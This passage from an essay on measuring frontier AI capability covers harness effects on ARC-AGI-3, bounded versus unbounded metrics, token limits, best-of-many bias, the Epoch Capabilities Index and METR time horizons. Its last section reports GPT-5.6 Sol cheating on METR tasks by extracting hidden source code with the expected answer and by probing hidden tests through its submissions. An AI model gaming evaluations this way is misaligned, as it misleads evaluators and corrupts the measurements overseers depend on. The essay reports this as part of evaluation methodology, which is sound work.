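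ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and treats them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different developers on equal terms, while the Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The Adapter result is therefore the better lower bound on Astra's maximum capability.

Mixing Adapter and Standard scores exaggerates progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first figure came from the Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

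The older model would also have scored higher with better support. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are the same features, retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI switched on both settings.

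Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% officially. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a harness can score well because its makers tuned it to the games in the test. If an independent test on unseen games confirmed the result, it would mean that much of the apparent progress from Opus 5 to Astra was achievable before Astra came out.

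The number of actions a model needs can still fall after its score has reached 100%. At maximum effort with the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A later model that needed only a tenth as many would be a faster learner, but its score could hardly be higher. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score would not show how well a system handles less clearly defined problems.

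### Will cheap models catch up?

Saturation also affects a larger argument, about whether small developers will draw level with the largest ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that they will. A "meek" model is one that a developer trains on a small, fixed budget, $1,000 in their main example. They compared it with a frontier model whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year, and measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

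loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective training compute. Better chips and methods increase C for both developers, but the frontier developer also spends more each year, so the gap between their losses grows at first. Each further doubling of C reduces the loss by less, however, and the loss can never go below 1.7. At their growth rates, the gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero.

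They found the same pattern when they converted loss into scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. But their curve for MMLU flattens at 80%, because no model in their data had scored higher. This made a past record the maximum for all future models, and two developers approaching the same maximum must converge. They also observed that models in a fixed price range were catching up with the best on MMLU-Pro, but scores on that test are capped too, at 100%.

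The three researchers saw part of this problem and warned that convergence on a nearly saturated benchmark may reflect the limits of the test, and that their model may not apply to reinforcement learning or to contests between AI systems.

A year later, all three helped write a more general paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which proved that the conclusion depends on the measure. If a score has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, both developers' scores rise towards the same highest value, and the gap between them must eventually close. The proof uses no facts about AI, so it applies to a test of any skill. So when cheap models catch up with expensive ones on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, it is no evidence that the best systems have stopped improving.

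On measures without an upper limit, the gap between developers may not close. Suppose effective compute C grows by a factor of a each year for the meek developer and by a larger factor b for the frontier developer. If performance rises with log C, the frontier's lead grows by log(b/a) every year. If performance rises only with log log C, which grows far more slowly, the lead settles at a constant. Fogelson and colleagues show that, for measures that grow reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C.

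Two familiar measures grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, at least in theory. One is log(1/error), which roughly counts the nines in a success rate. In base 10, it is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%. The other is the time horizon. If a task has n steps and the model fails each step with probability ε, it finishes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so this length grows tenfold whenever ε falls tenfold.

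Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's data. They assume that the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months. Effective compute grows about 11.4-fold a year at the frontier and 3.8-fold for the meek developer, who therefore moves along the same trend at 55% of the speed. Both start level with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Their formulas give these values:

| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, meek | Success on 4-hour tasks, frontier | Success on 4-hour tasks, meek |
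|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

On four-hour tasks, the gap between the two developers widens from 13 points to about 46 and then narrows to 8. Over the same years, the frontier developer's time horizon grows from about three times the meek developer's to about 200 times. The researchers call these results stylised and do not offer them as forecasts. A horizon of 14,000 hours is also far beyond anything METR could test.

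The result also depends on assumptions about spending and secrecy. If the frontier developer's revenue can't support ever-larger budgets, the difference in compute may shrink. If the largest companies keep their best methods to themselves, the others will catch up more slowly than the model predicts, even on a bounded score.

#### Why the last errors cost so much

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Their derivation has four steps.

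1. A model's loss L on a token is about −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct token. This leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove.
2. An answer of T tokens is right only if every token is right, so the model's accuracy is p^T, which equals e^(−LT).
3. When errors are rare, e^(−LT) is close to 1 − LT, so the error rate is about L × T.
4. The removable loss falls in proportion to C^(−α). Halving it, and with it the error rate, therefore means multiplying compute by 2^(1/α).

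The exponent of 0.155 from the loss formula above gives 2^(1/0.155), or about 87, which is close to their figure of 90. At the growth rates in the METR example, the frontier developer would take a little under two years to halve its error rate, and the meek developer would take a little over three.

By the same formula, reducing errors tenfold takes 10^(1/0.155), or about 2.8 million, times as much compute. Models A and B at the start of this section differ by that tenfold reduction in errors. On a test where 5% of the questions are faulty, an advance equivalent to a millionfold increase in compute could raise the score by only 1.7 points.

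These figures rest on strong simplifications. The derivation treats every token as an independent chance to fail, but a model that reasons before answering can notice and correct a mistake. It also assumes that errors on a benchmark fall in step with errors in predicting text, so it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. The result is also very sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, which Gundlach and colleagues also tried in their model, halving the error would take about 190,000 times as much compute, instead of about 90 times. The formula is therefore better evidence that removing the last few errors takes a lot of compute than it is of the exact amount.

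#### When a bounded score is the right measure

Sometimes a bounded score measures what people care about. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program is no more useful to someone who only wants to beat a human player. But chess programs can keep improving against each other. The Bradley-Terry model rates players' strength on a scale where a player ten times as strong as an opponent wins 91% of decisive games, one a hundred times as strong wins 99%, and one a thousand times as strong wins 99.9%. The last tenfold gain in strength raises the win rate by less than one percentage point.

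Some dangers depend mainly on whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, much of the harm is already possible, and further improvement may matter less than how many people can get such a model. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to reach such thresholds eventually. But they point out that other risks may have no natural upper limit, such as those that depend on how fast a cyberattack is or how well it adapts to active defenders.

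A measure with no upper limit can also level off. In some board games, players' ratings plateau as they use more compute on each move, although nothing in the rating system requires this. METR's time horizons have also shown sharply diminishing returns to more spending on each task. Such a plateau is better evidence of a real limit than a plateau at 95% on an exam, because an exam score cannot rise past 100% anyway.

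## How does the spending limit of a test affect the maximum it finds?

A benchmark can understate a system's maximum capability if the tester stops the system too early, even when the questions are sound and scores are well below the highest possible. Testers limit how many tokens a model may use on each task and count the task as failed if the model has not solved it by then. Under a limit of 10 million tokens, a model that needs 12 million to solve a task scores zero on it, the same as a model that could never solve it.

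When a test counts every task solved within the limit, a larger limit can't lower the score, because a model that solves a task within 10 million tokens has also solved it within 50 million. So if the score is still rising as the limit increases, the measured score is only a lower bound on the maximum.

### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI compared token use with human working time on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take people longer also took the models more tokens. Wasteful runs are unlikely to explain the whole result, because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task. AISI's rough estimate is thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

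Suppose a model needs one million tokens for each hour that a person would need. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it fails every task that would take a person more than two and a half hours, however capable it is, while a limit of 50 million gives it enough for a 50-hour task. One real example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

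Estimates differ on how fast the number of tokens needed grows as tasks get longer. AISI fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so ten times as much human work takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens. This is slower growth than its own rough guide implies. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how frontier models perform without written reasoning, suggests faster growth, as a tenfold increase in time horizon went with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. On any of these figures, a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

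The success rate a test measures rises gradually with its spending limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI and the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. Around 8% of the tasks were solved with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain such curves by looking at one task at a time. Successful runs on a given task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success rises from low to high over a fairly narrow range. That range differs from task to task, which makes the overall curve smooth.

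One long run can succeed where several short ones fail. If a task usually takes about 20 million tokens, ten runs of 5 million tokens each will nearly all fail, although together they use more than twice as many tokens as one successful run.

### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment on six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran five times on every task in five benchmarks under each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Models could keep submitting new answers, and the harness condensed earlier work when it grew too long. The team also used existing AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five. Both tests always included feedback.

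The gains in this table are measured from the upper end of the limits that testers usually set. A curve counts as flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in this study | Gain, points | Curves at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | mostly flat |
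| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | flat for the two oldest models, mostly rising for newer ones |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | mixed |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | all six flat |
| Capture-the-flag (short hacking tasks) | – | 50 million | – | all ten rising |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | three of five rising |

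The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems per model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A user who can't check answers should therefore expect a smaller gain from a bigger budget.

AISI's July summary of this work gives a much larger gain for software tasks, about 25%. It measures the gain from 1 million tokens, whereas the paper measures from 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by which point the models had already made most of their gains. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens therefore misses a large gain on these benchmarks, most of which a limit of 16 million would capture. Readers often can't tell which limit a test used, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks gave no token limit.

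#### Flat curves that could still rise

A flat curve may not show a model's maximum. To avoid endless loops, the harness ended a run when a model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 69% of runs ended in success, 31% ended because the model repeated itself, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. The curve went flat because the models had stopped trying anything new, so a harness that pushed them to try different approaches might get higher scores from the same models.

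Splitting the budget across several fresh runs can also raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On HealthBench, where longer runs added almost nothing, the share of conversations above the pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. The score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models benefited less from the split, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

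On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

### Did newer models do more, or only the same for less?

McFadyen and colleagues measured the three parts of the progress between model generations as follows:

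- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes single lucky successes.
- **Token efficiency** is how few output tokens a model needs for the tasks within its reach. They took the median over successful runs.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs in which a model solves a task within its reach.

For each benchmark, a regression estimated how each part changed with the model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. Dates run from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so a coefficient of 0.488 for reach means that the newest model could solve about 49 percentage points more of the tasks than the oldest, at average difficulty. The token coefficients are exponents of ten, so −0.599 means that the newest model used 10^(−0.599), or about a quarter, of the tokens the oldest used.

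| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | −0.165 (not significant) | +0.605 |
| Capture-the-flag | +0.488 | −0.599 (75% fewer) | +0.218 |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | −0.174 (33% fewer) | +0.146 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.030 (not significant) | +0.223 |
| HealthBench | +0.097 | −0.294 (49% fewer) | +0.009 (not significant) |
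| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | −0.092 (19% fewer) | +0.102 |

Reach rose on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and token efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, reach rose most among the harder tasks.

If newer models had only become cheaper to run, an older model with a larger budget would solve the same tasks. The best evidence that they have also improved in other ways comes from FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off before the limit. Extra tokens would probably have done little for them, yet newer models solved more of the problems. Newer models also generally had steeper curves of score against tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks. If they had only needed a quarter of the tokens to reach each score, their curves would have moved left on a logarithmic scale but kept the same slope.

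The evidence from the hacking tasks is less conclusive on its own, because all ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. An older model might have solved some of the tasks that only the newer models solved if it had been given several hundred million tokens.

Newer models take on harder tasks, which need more tokens, and this could hide some of their savings. The team repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve and found savings on the same four benchmarks, including 60% fewer tokens on the hacking tasks. FrontierMath had too few such problems to include.

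The line between reach and reliability is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has about a 9% chance of solving it at least twice in ten runs, while a model that solves it half the time almost certainly will. An improvement from 5% to 50% would usually count as new reach, although the older model could already solve the task occasionally. The same problem came up with reinforcement learning, where a base model's rare successes made it hard to say what training had added.

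The study covers only two developers and one simple harness. It counts tokens rather than money, so a newer model that uses fewer tokens may still cost more. The public FrontierMath problems may also have been in some newer models' training data. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026) partly supports these results. It also finds that score curves have moved upwards over time and that models can use larger budgets before their scores level off. But it finds no consistent trend in how much models gain per token, so the steeper curves may be specific to certain benchmarks. In the MIRI data, a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute with about 25 times as much inference compute, but performance still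 levels off eventually, and reaching the highest scores takes both training and inference compute.

### How the limit changes the apparent rate of progress

A low limit can also make progress look slower. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI estimated time horizons for short hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. For example, with a 60% steeper trend, a horizon that doubled every eight months at the lower limit would double every five months at the higher one.

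The limit was 20 times as high, but the time horizon was only 7 times as long. If the tokens a task needs grow in proportion to the time a person takes to do it, and nothing else limited the models, both would have grown by the same factor. Models probably failed some of the longer tasks for reasons that more tokens couldn't fix.

The 14-hour figure calls for caution because estimating a time horizon requires failures as well as successes, and at 50 million tokens the best models may have failed too few tasks to give a firm number. AISI had earlier kept the lower limit because, without it, success rates were "so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate", according to a passage that METR quotes. A low limit reveals differences between models that are hidden when they solve nearly every task, but the resulting scores no longer show what the models can do with more tokens.

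The other reason is that the 2-hour figure may be too low. AISI estimated the lower horizons by counting only the successes before each cut-off. METR points out that an agent might work differently if it knew its budget in advance, just as a person with a day for a job would plan differently from someone with a week. Models that knew they had only 2.5 million tokens might have solved more tasks within that limit, which would narrow the gap.

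Short runs are still useful for comparing models. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations apart using 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used five runs at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. But new models also solved tasks that were hard to predict from older models' results, so short runs may not show how much a model can do.

### When the best result is a lucky one

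Reporting the best of many results can make an estimate too high. If ten equally good systems are each scored with a random error of about 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. Because that score is partly luck, it is not a reliable lower bound on the maximum.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured this effect with 21 models and 16 benchmarks. To estimate how well a system would do if it sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, they had each model try each question ten times. Using the success rate of whichever model got the most right answers on each question would overestimate the system's performance, because that model may have been lucky. For example, if all 21 models have a 50% chance of getting a question right, the highest score among them will average about 7.9 out of ten, so this method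 gives 79% instead of 50%.

In the simplest case, the excess is approximately

σ × √(2 ln L / G)

Here σ measures how much a single result varies, L is the number of models and G is the number of attempts each model makes. The excess grows as models are added and halves when each model makes four times as many attempts.

On real benchmarks, the effect on accuracy was much smaller than in the coin-toss example, at 1.2% on average and 8.7% at most. Models solve many of the questions either every time or never, which leaves little room for luck. The same method also made the combined system look too cheap, with an average bias of 37.5%, because the cost of an answer varies far more than its accuracy.

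After correcting for luck, Fowler and colleagues found that always choosing the best model for each question would produce 54% fewer errors than using the best single model for every question. A real system would have to guess which model to use, so this reduction is an upper limit on what it could achieve.

Fowler and colleagues' larger headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, assumes that all 21 models try each question ten times and that a free and infallible judge picks out a right answer if there is one. Average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 95.2%, but the average cost of a question rises about 55-fold, from $0.17 to $9.34, even though the abstract describes comparisons at equal cost. They expect that a system could save much of that money by stopping at the first right answer.

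A perfect judge also makes some tests far too easy. The combined system scores 100% on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond with 210 attempts per question, but random guessing would almost certainly find every right answer in that many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

The gains McFadyen and colleagues report from repeated attempts depend partly on how accurate the automated judge was. On Humanity's Last Exam, it wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so over ten attempts such errors would add about half a percentage point at most. On HealthBench, where the pass mark was 0.38, it scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and about as many too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. They would in an average, but a conversation counts as passed if any of the ten attempts passes,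 so a score that is too high can turn a failure into a pass, while one that is too low often makes no difference. If the errors were independent, 84% of groups of ten would contain at least one score that was more than 0.2 too high. The errors tended to fall on the same conversations, which weakens the effect, but some of the rise from 50% to 78% may still be due to the judge.

Testers should still count rare successes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that measuring average performance takes many runs, while finding the frontier requires the best case, which is what an agent can do with enough resources to get around incidental failures. A model can't complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones by guessing, so a single success shows that it is able to complete them. Four failures afterwards are evidence about its reliability.

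### What is a score worth if it takes unlimited spending?

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues raised this objection in 2025, in a passage that METR quotes. They noted that AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost no problems with one attempt at each, over 15% with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million. If accuracy keeps rising with every retry, a score measured with no spending limit may depend more on how many attempts the tester is willing to run than on the system itself.

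*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives this objection some support. It tracks four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution. Making ten times as many independent attempts raises the rating by exactly 400 points, because the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger set. At small budgets, several systems gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, so they were making good use of their earlier work. At larger budgets, the systems kept improving but had no lasting advantage over making independent attempts.

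However, AISI's cyber tests had small budgets. In the March 2026 tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The limit for The Last Ones was about $80 a run. An expert who charged $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours of work. In the terms of Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, this is a larger task that needs more tokens but still costs little relative to a person's work.

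Failed runs also cost money, so Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which Erol and colleagues call cost-of-pass. This invented example shows how that cost can change with the token limit.

| Token limit | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 1% | $40 |
| 20 million | $4 | 25% | $16 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |

AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks also fell and then rose. They suggest that evaluators look for the point where this cost is lowest, to avoid overspending. That suits someone who wants the work done cheaply, but in this example a test that stopped at 20 million tokens would miss a sixth of the successes, possibly including those on the hardest tasks.

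METR describes another approach: put a value on each score, subtract the cost, and let every system spend whatever gives the best net result. Extra attempts no longer improve the result once they cost more than they are worth. But how much a score is worth depends on who is paying. A company that wants routine bugs fixed would stop early, while a government that wants to break into one particular network might pay thousands of times as much for a single success.

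High-budget tests can also reveal abilities before they become cheap. If a task costs $10,000 per success today, two tenfold price drops would bring that to $100. A tester with a $100 limit would probably discover the ability only then, and might mistake it for a new one.

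## Which trends show that frontier capability is rising?

When a new model sets a record, an older model might have matched it with more money, a better harness or a few more attempts. Evidence that the maximum has risen has to rule this out, so it needs to meet four conditions:

- The new system solves tasks that no earlier system solved at any budget, and testers gave the earlier systems a serious try.
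- The test has headroom, so that a better system can score higher.
- Both systems face the same tasks in the same harness, or each works in the best harness available to it.
- Testers give both systems the same budget or, better still, publish their whole score curves.

The clearest evidence that frontier capability is rising is an older system whose curve flattens below a score that a newer one reaches. McFadyen and colleagues found that their two oldest models levelled off on FrontierMath, while newer ones solved more of the problems. Most published trends meet only some of the conditions.

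A count of the problems that any model has ever solved comes close to meeting the first condition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives such a count for the 48 hardest problems in the original FrontierMath. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, six in each. Only one of the eight had never been solved before, which raised the total from eight to nine. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 problems, four of which no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

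A model can raise its score by solving familiar problems more reliably, but this count rises only when a model solves a problem that none had solved before. More attempts by testers can also raise the count. The harness also differed between models, since Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website. The test also ran short of unsolved problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on the corrected version by June 2026.

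### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Hard benchmarks now lose their headroom within a year or two, so Epoch AI joins many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which a score depends on the gap between a model's capability, C, and a benchmark's difficulty, D, and on the benchmark's steepness, α. A program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This invented example shows what two models would score on an easy and a hard test if α were 0.2 for both:

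| | Easy test, D = 130 | Hard test, D = 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, C = 140 | 88% | 5% |
| Newer model, C = 160 | 99.8% | 73% |

The newer model's advantage shows up clearly on the hard test but hardly at all on the easy one. Comparing models that never took the same test works only if enough other models took both tests, because their results show how the tests differ in difficulty.

Epoch AI sets its capability scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

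Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Each year's gain equals 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The record among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The analysis uses data from September 1, 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out.

The 14-point trend is a straight line fitted to 13 record-setting models. Epoch AI estimated its uncertainty by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index. Neighbouring records are too close to rank with confidence. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, scores 161.7. The rise since December 2024 is clear, because the interval for o1, the record holder at that time, is much lower,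 from 140.9 to 143.7.

The uncertainty also makes short pauses hard to interpret. For a record-setting model released in June 2026, the 90% prediction interval was 8 points wide, or about seven months of progress. No model beat Claude Fable 5 in the next 12 weeks of data, but an earlier gap between records had lasted more than three months, so this was not good evidence of a slowdown.

Unlike a price chart, the index shows whether a cheap model is also the most capable. GPT-5.6 Luna cut the cost of an old GPQA-Diamond score 725-fold, but its index value of 156.2 equals the record from February 2026, five months before its release. When Luna came out, the record was 162.5.

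#### How much of the rise came from spending?

The index does not hold budgets constant, so it fails the fourth condition. Five of the 13 record-setting models are Pro versions from OpenAI, which use more compute on each question than the standard versions. Epoch AI's table includes both versions, and comparing them gives a rough idea of what the extra compute adds.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
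|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The standard versions alone gained 11.6 points in the year from o3 to GPT-5.5, so the Pro versions cannot account for most of the trend. But newer standard versions may also use more tokens than older ones, and the index provides no way to subtract the effect of those extra tokens. The gap between standard and Pro scores seems to be growing, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure. A growing gap would fit the finding that newer models make better use of large budgets.

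#### Are equal steps equally important?

The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. For a given benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. This follows from the S-shaped function σ, which the researchers chose. A different function could keep the same ranking but space the models differently, so how straight the trend is depends partly on that choice.

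The index also can't show how much a higher score matters in practice. A ten-point gain might make a useless model useful for one job and make no difference for another.

Some of the apparent acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year may come from the choice of tests. If benchmark authors wrote more tests of mathematics and programming around the time reasoning models appeared, the index would have shifted towards what these models do best. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in some other measures of capability, but they provide independent support only if they use different kinds of tasks.

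### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a unit that means something outside AI, namely hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

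chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Epoch AI's index uses the same formula, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. The curve relating success rate to task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it also predicts a 20% chance of success on tasks about ten times as long as the 50% horizon, or about 120 hours. METR's tasks are too short to check that prediction.

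The first four rows of this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.3 to 4.9 hours. The next three rows include the correction and come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
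| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
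| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable estimate |

According to the writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, the horizon has doubled about every 188 days since 2019 and about every 129 days since 2023.

This series meets the conditions fairly well up to the end of 2025. All the models faced largely the same tasks. METR limits tokens and time, but checks whether the limits were high enough for each model. Changing METR's testing software made little difference, as o3's horizon on the new tasks was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are also so far apart that measurement error cannot explain the rise.

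But a longer horizon does not always mean that a model can solve new tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A later model could get a longer horizon by solving some of the tasks GPT-5 always failed, or by succeeding more reliably on those with mixed results, and the horizon alone does not show which happened.

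The estimated rate of progress depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. METR also warns that its tasks are neater than most real work and that its human times come from people new to the project.

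#### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's January set has too few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of its tasks are rated at eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them, so the times for the other 26 are estimates. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can move that figure a long way. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 60.6 hours, five times the central estimate. The same shortage of hard tasks may affect AISI's 14-hour estimate for hacking tasks.

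METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the task set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In October, the latest update Metavert found on METR's page was still the one from May. For the most capable models of 2026, the series therefore gives at best a lower bound and can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

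#### Three horizons for one model

Scoring rules can matter more than the model when there are so few long tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

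| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model makes ten runs at very long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Counting the cheated runs as failures gives a success rate of 20%. Excluding them gives 40% (two of five), and counting them as successes gives 70%. Only the last method puts these tasks within the model's 50% horizon.

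The right way to score a run in which the model cheated depends on whether it could have solved the task without cheating. Counting the run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it couldn't. Excluding these runs avoids both errors, but for Sol it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

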